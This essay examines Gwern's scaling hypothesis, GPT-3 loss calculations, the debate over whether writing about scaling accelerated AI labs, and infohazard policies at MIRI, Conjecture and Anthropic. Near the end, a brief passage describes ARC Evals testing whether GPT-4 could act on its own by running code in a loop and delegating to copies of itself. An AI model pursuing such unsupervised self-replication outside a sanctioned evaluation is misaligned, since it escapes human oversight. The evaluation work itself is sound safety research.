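# Gwern's "The Scaling Hypothesis" and the debate over discussing AI capabilities in public

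## What Gwern's 2020 essay argued about GPT-3 and scale

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when model size, data and computing power grow far enough. A few researchers had believed something like it for decades. In May 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen began an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis* and kept revising it through the rest of that year. The essay argued that the idea had become hard to dismiss because of GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI had just announced and that was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Readers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, soon asked whether saying this in public would push AI companies into a race.

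### Prediction, loss and compute

Given a passage, a language model such as GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. Researchers call this pretraining when they do it on huge amounts of raw text, before any training for a particular task.

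Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a test text. Natural logarithms give a loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Exponentiating the average loss, using the same base as the logarithm, gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, which is a loss of about 2.3 nats or 3.3 bits.

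Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total is about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

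A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how loss depends on model size, data and compute. They trained many models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a power law as any of the three grew. For instance, doubling the number of parameters reduced loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law, and it predicts only a model's loss, not its intelligence.

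### From few-shot learning to the scaling hypothesis

Gwern started from GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 worked examples of a task and had it complete the next case, without changing its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several, against a previous best of 68%. The fill-in-the-blank format that helped GPT-3 on this test made the smallest model almost 20% worse. Other results were less consistent. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, while a much smaller model trained specifically for the task scored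 36.6%.

Gwern called this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and correctly stressed that OpenAI had built in no mechanism for it. But Brown and colleagues were looking for the effect, and they trained eight models of increasing size partly to see whether learning from the prompt would improve with scale. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

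Brown and colleagues found that prediction kept improving along the same power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Gwern had expected the curve to start bending by 100 billion parameters. That it hadn't was, for Gwern, a reason to think that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful.

Gwern then turns to deep learning in general, using the phrase "blessings of scale" for a pattern in which problems that seem to need clever algorithms go away once the network, the data and the compute are large enough. Some of the clearest examples come from video games. An agent trained on a few hundred levels gets good at those and worse at others, but one trained on thousands begins to cope with levels it has never seen.

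Gwern offers a best guess at why size would produce general skill instead of better memorising. The essay treats a big network as many small sub-models that compete to explain the data. Sub-models that memorise have an early advantage because they are easy to find. For example, a table of stored sums is simpler than an algorithm for adding, and with little data it predicts just as well. But the internet contains too many sums to store, so the table has to keep growing while the algorithm stays the same size. Eventually the algorithm becomes the simplest way to predict the text, and training settles on it. Across many slightly different tasks, the simplest solution may be a general procedure for working out what the task is.

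Parts of this story have held up reasonably well. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a similar account, marked as speculative, in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026). In this account, large datasets describe the same thing hundreds of times in slightly different words, so fitting the shared structure is easier than fitting each instance. But Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, observed in 2024 that models still memorise the internet, down to obscure strings of characters, because examples of thinking come mixed up with knowledge in the training text. There is also still no agreed underlying theory, and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why loss follows a power law.

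Gwern's most ambitious claim, called the pretraining thesis, is that a model that predicted text as well as a person, at about 0.7 bits per character, would have to understand what a person understands. Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together, and each of these reduces the loss a lot. What it learns later reduces the loss very little. Always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, reduces it by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track over ten sentences of whether someone in a story is alive reduces it by far less. Yet readers find such errors glaring. Gwern concluded that the last fractions of a bit reflect causality, logic and common sense.

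Together, these steps support what Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, compute is also essential and each component can scale, but researchers must still invent the right components one by one, much as if rebuilding a brain module by module. The remaining obstacle is mostly money under the strong hypothesis and a decade or two of research under the weak one.

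### The loss calculation and its units

Gwern tried to put numbers on the next step. For GPT-2 the essay gives a loss of about 3.3, the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10. For GPT-3 it uses a formula for loss as a function of compute C, in petaflop/s-days, and then applies the same formula to a model with a thousand times the compute:

GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

1,000 times the compute: 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 1.24

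So GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, Gwern reasoned, and if that bought so much new ability, what would a further 30% buy?

The halving is a mistake of units. The figure for GPT-2 is in bits, while the formula is almost certainly in nats. Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and their own compute law gives 1.76 for a training run of GPT-3's size, very close to Gwern's 1.73. Brown and colleagues present their curve as a continuation of that law. As a further check, the Kaplan formula for model size puts a model as big as GPT-2 at 2.30 nats, which is a perplexity of 10. In matching units the figures look like this:

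| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

The loss fell by about a quarter, while perplexity nearly halved. Gwern's argument still holds and is arguably stronger with these figures. Few-shot learning had appeared with a 25% drop in loss, and the formula predicted a 28% drop for the next thousandfold increase in compute. The next step would therefore be about as large as the one that had just surprised people, though the essay made it look considerably smaller.

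The length of the extrapolation is a more serious problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas for compute and for data contradict each other when extended far enough, so the trend must break somewhere. They estimated that it would break at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, give or take an order of magnitude. That is less than three times GPT-3's compute, and Gwern's 1.24 lies well beyond it. Gwern made the forecast conditional on the curve continuing, but a pure power law lets the loss fall toward zero, and text has some randomness that no model can predict. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 adds a constant to account for this randomness.

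Gwern's comparison of GPT-3 with people holds up least well. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, assuming 4.3 characters per token, the average in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used. This is already below the 0.7 that Gwern took as human performance, yet GPT-3 did not understand everything a human reader does. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different texts, but it suggests that these figures can't establish a threshold for human-level understanding. In a footnote, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had twice a person's error and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times the compute. However, the evidence for "twice" came from perplexities, and halving a perplexity requires a much smaller improvement than halving a loss. If the gap is a factor of two in perplexity, the same formula gives roughly 40,000 times the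 compute. Gwern rightly called the extrapolation irresponsible.

### Hardware overhang

Gwern thought that a model much larger than GPT-3 was easily affordable. The essay puts GPT-3's training cost at around $5 million and its compute at only twice an estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. It suggests that models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of $10 million to $100 million, far less than the cost of a particle collider.

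Gwern uses the term "hardware overhang" to mean that computers able to run much stronger AI already exist, but nobody is using them for it. He traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in the 1990s that supercomputers powerful enough for serious AI research would exist long before AI researchers got to use them, because their owners would prefer to run physics simulations. Gwern adds that the gap widens once a large model exists. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware that trained it can afterwards run thousands of copies, and engineers can compress the model or reuse it as part of other systems.

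With such an overhang, progress depends more on decisions than on inventions. If the hardware and money were already available, only the conviction to use them was missing. Gwern credited OpenAI with that conviction and thought its larger rivals lacked it.

### The doubts, and nostalgebraist's objection

Gwern was less sure of the theory than the essay's reputation suggests. Gwern called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but wrote that it had never seemed convincing, because many methods could achieve intelligence in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Text might contain so little evidence of reasoning that learning it would take more text than exists. Models might be far too small, or the architecture might be wrong and stop improving early. Models might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to think. Gwern answered these doubts by pointing to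 GPT-3, where pretraining had apparently worked. When an imaginary questioner asked which abilities the next drop in loss would bring, Gwern answered "I don't know", and knew of no one who did.

*larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) questions this link between loss and ability. Its author, nostalgebraist, is a blogger who ran a Tumblr bot on increasingly large models and had read tens of thousands of samples of their output. The post splits the enthusiasts' case into four claims. nost accepts the first three, which are that loss will keep falling with more compute and data, that it might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities. nost doubts the fourth, that falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter. If the abilities that matter emerge only with the last small reduction in loss, reaching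 them could take a hundred orders of magnitude more compute.

The only evidence for the fourth claim was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nost doubted that the tests could show it. A few-shot score depends both on whether the model can do the task and on whether it can infer from the prompt which task the tester has in mind, and bigger models improve at both. Translation experiments by the pseudonymous researcher janus suggested that GPT-3 could already translate French and that the examples only identified the task. In a comment on the post, janus reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task, 50% after ten examples, and 76% with no examples when the prompt looked like Python documentation. nost also pointed out that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the shared benchmarks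 once researchers had trained it on the task.

nost argued that scale mostly removes noise. In this view, a larger model writes for longer before it produces something absurd, but its failures are just as bad, and what looks like abstract reasoning is a longer run of luck. nost predicted that language models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and that their reasoning would amount to little.

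This objection was stronger against the evidence of 2020 than against the conclusion. Benchmark scores did mostly rise gradually, as nost says. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a LessWrong post that charted GPT-3's results, found similar, roughly linear gains across most types of task, with arithmetic, word unscrambling and one reasoning test as the main exceptions. But janus made a good case that gradual improvement can still have impressive results, because removing noise can turn a useless system into a reliable one. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it finishes more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. nost conceded that this was a new argument, and had by then added a note that early results from a large set of new tests showed some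 abilities appearing rather suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

### How both positions had fared by 2026

Gwern returned to the subject in May 2022 with *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which reports that the scaling curves had still not bent. It predicts that parameter counts would stop growing for a while, because Hoffmann and colleagues' work implied that labs had been training very large models on too little text. It also suggests that automated mathematics might soon improve suddenly.

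The basic claim that bigger models with more compute get better has held up well. In 2026 Millidge described it as something the whole AI industry rests on, although making it work takes very careful engineering. The relation between lower loss and ability is less simple. Millidge argues that better prediction of web text once brought better mathematics with it, but that the link weakens with scale, because a model has a great deal of gossip and forum chatter to learn before new mathematics makes much difference to its average loss. Hard mathematical text also often has a lower loss than an ordinary blog, because a proof is fairly predictable to a reader who follows it, while a blogger's stray names and odd word choices are not. Many of the last bits a model learns are therefore trivia, which counts against the idea that they are the deepest and comes close to one of the doubts Gwern had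 listed. Labs responded by filling pretraining with mathematics and code, paying experts to write out their work, and generating synthetic examples of skills that are rare on the web.

Labs also train models after pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem and the training procedure rewards a good outcome, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. From 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, labs used this at scale to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which also uses more compute per answer. Leading models now prove new theorems and build entire codebases, so nost's forecast that little would come of abstract reasoning was wrong about these systems.

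It is harder to say whether the forecast was wrong about pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and pretraining data changed over the same years, so their contributions are hard to separate. In the comments under the 2021 post, nost had also guessed at part of the remedy. nost described human reasoning as a "babbler" that produces drafts and a critic that rejects most of them, and doubted that a plain language model would develop the critic by itself. Models that reason at length do something similar when they try an approach, find the flaw and start again. The main difference is that one network both drafts and criticizes.

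The strong scaling hypothesis has held up better than the weak one, because nobody had to assemble a brain from separately invented modules. Gwern never claimed that next-word prediction would be enough by itself. GPT was "not the whole picture, but a big part", and in the 2020 essay Gwern already imagined a far larger model at the core of a reinforcement-learning agent that would practise on thousands of tasks, including coding. Millidge points out that "scaling" has meant parameters, then data, then reinforcement learning and time spent reasoning, but only the relationship between model size, data and pretraining loss follows a well-established law.

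## 2020 to 2022: did writing about scaling change what AI labs did?

If the hardware and money to build much larger models already existed in 2020, an essay that convinced people to build them could have been dangerous even if it contained no new technical facts. There is decent evidence that AI labs changed course after GPT-3, but very little that Gwern's writing caused the change.

### How Gwern saw the labs

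In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment" and start spending heavily to catch up. The obvious candidates were Google's two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Both had the chips, budgets and people, but Gwern thought they lacked "a vision".

Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical. It would build a model as big as GShard, which uses only some of its parameters on any given input, but mostly because it hoped to put something similar into Google Translate. In his view, DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis and assumed that its staff and private code would stop anyone from copying the complicated system it planned to build. It also had no need to gamble, because Google funded it. Gwern dismissed Facebook's lab as uninterested and was unsure about the Chinese companies, which seemed distracted by easy money from surveillance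 and online shopping.

OpenAI had fewer staff than DeepMind and no patron like Google. Gwern described its strategy as a startup's bet on a secret, which was that the scaling hypothesis was true. On this reading, OpenAI had set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit because it needed investors to pay for compute. It also had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own approach. Gwern thought that rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Gwern also quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, making a similar point about the rise of deep learning. He said that the ideas existed, and that researchers needed data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

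Gwern's evidence for this picture was indirect, mainly scornful Twitter posts by researchers and the absence of competing models. On 26 October 2020 Gwern noted that nobody had yet matched GPT-3, or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with another dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input). But GPT-3 had been out for only five months, a short time to plan, train and publish a model of that size. Gwern also admitted to being unsure what Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, believed. Legg had been predicting since 2009 that growth in computing power would bring human-level AI by about 2028, so at least one DeepMind leader probably needed little persuading about scaling.

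### The Wiener argument

Gwern introduces this account of the labs with a passage from *The Human Use of Human Beings* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener starts with codebreaking, where the most valuable thing to know about a message is that it isn't gibberish. The fact that an atomic bomb could be built was a similar secret. Wiener estimates that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some 50%" of the way to it, and that capable people anywhere would then need only a few years to find it themselves.

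This suggests that OpenAI gave away the main secret when it published the GPT-3 results, before Gwern had written about them. However, nobody could doubt that the atomic bomb worked, while plenty of researchers read the GPT-3 paper and saw only an expensive model that often lost to smaller, specialised ones. An essay that explained what the results meant could therefore have given away something that the paper had not.

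In the introduction to "The Scaling Hypothesis", Gwern predicted that few organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", because the hypothesis was so unpopular and so hard to prove in advance. But in October 2025, Gwern added the note "Roughly, yes" to a later passage that asks whether GPT-3 will start such a race.

### The "AI overhang" thread

Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, expected a race much sooner. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (LessWrong, July 2020), Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, on a timescale of months. The argument was mostly about budgets. Jones put GPT-3's total cost, including labour, at perhaps $15 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them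 could afford a $1 billion model once its executives began to see language models as a source of profit.

A commenter asked why Google hadn't already trained such a model in private, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Gwern replied with the essay's account of the labs. One reader promised to share the reply on Reddit and Hacker News. Another objected that OpenAI cared more about the public good than most AI groups, and that Gwern's comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". The first reader answered that the physicist Michael Nielsen had already posted it on Twitter.

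In reply to the objection, one commenter argued that technology executives would wonder on their own why a competitor had something they lacked. The commenter thought OpenAI's API, which let outside programmers use GPT-3, was far more provocative than any comment because it showed people the evidence directly. The commenter was puzzled that OpenAI had given its rivals such clear notice and guessed that the API might be a demonstration for investors.

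Someone else answered that an easy thought doesn't necessarily lead to action. Any carmaker could have decided in the previous fifteen years that electric cars were the future, yet the traditional ones had been slow to switch. This is partly reassuring, since slow companies are less able to race. But it also undermines the previous reply, because if having the thought isn't enough to move a large company, a good argument circulating among its staff could be part of what does.

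The thread contains a small example of what the objector feared. When a reader doubted that Google had any use for GPT-3 that would justify the cost, Gwern suggested using it to produce embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) for search and advertising. Gwern thought better embeddings should be worth billions at Google's scale. Another commenter pointed out that Google already used BERT, a smaller language model of its own, in its search engine, so the suggestion was sensible but not entirely new to Google.

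Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later chose to curate Jones's post, which meant sending it to a wider audience. Habryka had worried that it was an infohazard, information whose spread could cause harm, because it might encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety. When Jones asked what had settled the matter, Habryka replied that talking openly about an overhang would help people to coordinate, and that enough people in machine learning already held the view for one more article to make little difference. Jones had also paid more attention to safety than the next person to write on the subject probably would. Finally, curation would mostly reach readers who cared about safety, while the post had already found a large audience elsewhere. (The technology site Slashdot carried it on 28 July.)

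The points about audience are fairly convincing, but they only justify curating a post that was already popular and don't settle whether anyone should have written it. Habryka's claim that the view was already fairly common is also hard to reconcile with Gwern's comment in the same thread that Google's labs did not believe in scaling. If Gwern was right, the people whose opinions mattered most could still have been persuaded.

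### Was OpenAI itself the problem?

In a separate LessWrong discussion that August, participants discussed whether OpenAI's work was increasing the danger from AI. One defended OpenAI, arguing that using as much compute as possible now would leave less of an overhang, and so fewer surprises later. A critic asked what would happen if OpenAI reached general intelligence during the speed-up.

They also disagreed about how much difference OpenAI made. The critic accepted Gwern's account and concluded that, without OpenAI, nobody would have built vastly larger models for years. The defender replied that models had been growing anyway. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG largely to test some software. The defender argued that companies like these would scale up one paper at a time because bigger models worked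 better, whatever the companies believed about intelligence. On this view, OpenAI's conviction put it ahead by "a handful of years" at most.

Another commenter thought that a handful of years was a great deal if general intelligence might arrive around 2028. This commenter proposed a rough rule for when someone attempts a scaling project, which a reader then corrected to something like this:

resources × fanaticism > threshold

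For example, the necessary hardware had to fall to about $1,000 before anyone was fanatical enough to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012. The rule is only a metaphor, but it helps show how persuasion might matter. Gwern's essay cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance halves every 16 months. At that rate, doubling a lab's conviction would bring its project forward by 16 months, and increasing it by 10% would bring the project forward by about two months. An essay could therefore change the timing of something that was going to happen anyway. The defender of OpenAI did not think a gap of that size mattered much for safety research, and preferred OpenAI getting there in 2024 to someone else getting there in 2026.

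### What the labs did, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws |
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| By 3 June 2020 | Gwern's May newsletter, which discusses GPT-3, is online |
| By July 2020 | OpenAI gives selected users access to GPT-3 through its API |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher (280 billion parameters) |
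| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, far more text) |
| April 2022 | Google publishes PaLM (540 billion parameters) |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

This order of events is weak evidence that the essay had an influence. The GPT-3 paper, Gwern's first discussion of it and the API all appeared within about two months, so even knowing the exact day DeepMind decided to build Gopher would not let us separate their effects.

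When a LessWrong user asked for an update in 2022, Gwern replied that both DeepMind and Google Brain had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020". Gwern thought DeepMind had shifted fairly quickly, judging by when it had apparently started work on Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly, but gave no start date for Gopher. An early start would fit the theory that DeepMind was persuaded by the essay, but it would fit at least as well with the theory that it was persuaded by GPT-3, and DeepMind may have planned a large language model before either appeared.

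An early start by DeepMind would also count against the essay's description of the company as too attached to its own approach to respond in time. In 2021, Gwern was still writing that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling and that OpenAI was relying on past success. DeepMind published Gopher that December, so when Gwern wrote this, it was very likely already working on the model or had finished training it. Gwern's own rule of thumb was that a newly released paper is more than six months behind the best work inside a lab. Anyone judging the labs' beliefs from their publications was therefore relying on old information.

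Jones had expected a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 within months, but growth was much slower. Estimated at six operations per parameter per token, Gopher's training compute was about 1.6 times GPT-3's and Chinchilla's about 1.9 times. PaLM, Google's largest published language model nearly two years after GPT-3, reached about 8 times. Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill" and wrote that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than it had seemed, adding, "I am not unhappy about this."

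Facebook fits poorly with the theory that labs held back from scaling because they lacked conviction. According to Gwern, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was still scoffing at scaling in 2022. Yet the company was buying large amounts of hardware, and its most interesting research relied on scale. Gwern thought Facebook's researchers were adopting scaling reluctantly because they needed results worth publishing. By May 2022 the company was also releasing its own counterpart to GPT-3. Competition can apparently lead a lab to scale up even when its best-known scientist thinks the idea is wrong.

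### The shock that moved Google

Gwern's anniversary essay of May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, describes how the reception of GPT-3 changed. Researchers at first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Half a year later, after people had spent months sharing samples from the API, the paper had won a best paper award and researchers were saying they had expected it. By 2022 several organisations had built their own versions of the model. Gwern still considered scaling a minority view among researchers, many of whom were hostile to it.

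Gwern later said that the most important wrong prediction in the same essay was that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Gwern describes as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface. Nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. In the later notes Gwern calls this the "Sputnik moment", a phrase Gwern had used in the 2020 essay when asking how rivals would respond to GPT-3. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and had DeepMind concentrate on what became Gemini, a competitor to ChatGPT. According to Gwern, this also ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model trained on many kinds of tasks, including games and robotics.

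Both of Google's labs had taken up scaling well before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT made Google's leadership treat large language models as more urgent and made the company more willing to release them publicly. The hardware industry could also respond quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and that their factories could easily switch to new designs.

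### Who says the essay persuaded them

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Gwern in August 2024, introduced him as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI", but didn't name any of them. A brief search found no first-hand statements from lab staff confirming this. Gwern may still have influenced them, since people rarely record which essay changed their mind, but Patel's remark alone isn't enough to show that he changed any lab's strategy.

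In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern gives a motive for writing the essay that had little to do with the labs. After seeing the few-shot results in the GPT-3 paper, Gwern found people on Twitter treating them as proof that scaling worked badly, and was angry enough to write a reply. Gwern also credits Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, and Legg with having been right about scaling, which they clearly did not learn from the essay. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, so at least one new lab got its belief in scaling directly from people who had worked on GPT-3.

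The evidence that Gwern influenced individual readers is better. One commenter under Jones's post reported that the words "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June 2020, next to a link to Gwern's May newsletter. They also wrote that two of Gwern's comments had changed how they thought about theories of AI. Jones reported dropping everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, but credited the model and knew of nobody else who had reacted that way. Jones and the commenter were both already reading LessWrong, and neither described trying to change what a lab did.

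Some people kept quiet because they worried about persuading others of the scaling hypothesis. *Just Pivot to AI* says its writer had opposed any impressive AI project because it might convince more people of the hypothesis, and relented only when the idea no longer seemed to be a secret.

That caution makes sense if few researchers were convinced that scaling would work. Kaplan and colleagues had published their measurements, and a team at Baidu had published similar ones in 2017, which Gwern thinks most researchers ignored. A persuasive essay could therefore matter without revealing anything new, most plausibly by helping a researcher at a large company argue for a bigger compute budget. Such an effect would leave almost no public trace. But OpenAI's GPT-3 was probably more convincing than an essay. By the summer of 2020 it was writing working code for anyone with access to the API, and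 the same researcher could show it to a sceptical manager.

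## 2022 to 2024: calls to keep AI capabilities ideas private

The case for keeping capabilities ideas private starts from a race between capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and alignment research, which tries to make them pursue what people want. Many people on LessWrong believed that alignment was the harder problem, that far fewer people were working on it, and that a powerful AI built without a solution could kill everyone. On these assumptions, anything that speeds up capabilities leaves less time for alignment. Publication also can't be undone, while someone who keeps an idea private can still publish it later.

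The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, acted on this worry early. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI thought that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more capable AI, much as probability theory had helped people invent machine learning. Its researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to worry whether each new idea was safe to share.

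Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, asked alignment researchers to agree on which results to publish and what to do with the rest. A commenter suggested publishing a result only if it adds more alignment per unit of capabilities than future research will on average. Suppose that alignment and capabilities each need 100 more units of progress, and that the field produces one unit of alignment for every two of capabilities. When capabilities research has made its 100 units of progress, alignment research will have made only 50. A paper that adds one unit to each raises alignment's total at that point to 50.5, so it is worth publishing even though it speeds up capabilities. A paper that adds one unit of alignment and three of capabilities lowers the total to 49.5.

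Kosoy replied that this rule is too lenient for people whose work is usually much better than average, because a result that barely passes takes time they could have spent on better ones. Most of the later disagreements were about this ratio, although nobody can measure progress in such units.

According to LessWrong's page on *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "information hazard" in a 2011 paper as a very broad term. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people also used "infohazard" for information that harms whoever learns it. A faster way to train AI, by contrast, helps the person who learns it but harms everyone if it spreads. Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind of information.

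### Two companies' policies

Two weeks later, the London AI safety company Conjecture published the rules it had written for its own staff. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) divides projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** staff may discuss it with particular groups, such as the whole company or another safety organisation.
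- **Public:** staff may tell anyone, though they should still use discretion.

Each secret or private project at Conjecture had a document listing who knew about it. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. Staff could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Conjecture could make a private project public only if everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including executives.

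Conjecture kept secrets even from most of its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that 30 people all keep it is 74%. If each person has a 95% chance, it is 21%. But the company recognised that secrecy had drawbacks. It estimated that 99% of ideas are useful only as "brain food" for other people, and it expected that keeping secrets from friends and colleagues would be emotionally hard.

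Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023) criticised the argument that publishing does little harm if others will soon make the same discovery. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to reason in steps before it answers. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that used GPT-3, knew about the technique long before labs began training models to use it. Conjecture put the delay at a few years. It was closer to 18 months, still a long time, since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and Google researchers published the technique in January 2022.

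Conjecture also argued that small early speed-ups have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential at first. This is misleading, because if capabilities double every year, a one-off gain of 5% brings every later milestone forward by about 26 days, whether the gain comes early or late. A discovery has a larger effect only if it also speeds up further research. Conjecture made a stronger point when it said that many researchers could each excuse a small speed-up, and that these would add up.

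Anthropic made a narrower commitment in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), which said that the company generally didn't publish capabilities research, such as ways to make language models more efficient, because it did not want to speed up progress. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that the company considered no research area automatically safe to publish and had a formal review for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe.

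The sentence about not publishing is still on Anthropic's website, but the word "generally" allows many exceptions, and outsiders can't easily check what a company has decided not to publish. Anthropic also wrote that it had held back the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, and began deploying it only once publicly available models were closer to it. It didn't maintain that restraint, and from Claude 3 Opus in 2024 onwards it released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

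### Requests to everyone else

In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Nate Soares (2023), who led MIRI, asked people whose direct purpose was to make AI more powerful to stop until researchers understood what they were doing. He called such work "highly anti-social". The request did not cover alignment researchers whose work sometimes helped capabilities as a side effect.

One commenter objected that this exception made the post pointless, since no reader would think they were the problem. Another replied that many people see faster progress as a benefit, and that anyone could find the post. A job-seeker asked whether it would be wrong to build web pages for OpenAI or work at a hedge fund that invested in AI. The answer was to build products with existing models, and to avoid even web or infrastructure jobs at a company advancing the frontier.

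A commenter in the thread also gave an example of safety work that may have helped capabilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group called ARC Evals tested whether the model could act on its own by letting it run code in a loop and delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI described the test in GPT-4's system card, its public report on the model's risks. The commenter suggested that this had inspired AutoGPT, a popular program that made GPT-4 plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. But the commenter understood that many others, such as the developers of LangChain, were already building similar things, and guessed that the system card had made no more than a few weeks' difference. The commenter thought the benefits of the testing were much larger. The thread contains no evidence from AutoGPT's developers, but this guess is one of the few attempts to estimate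 how much a disclosure helped capabilities.

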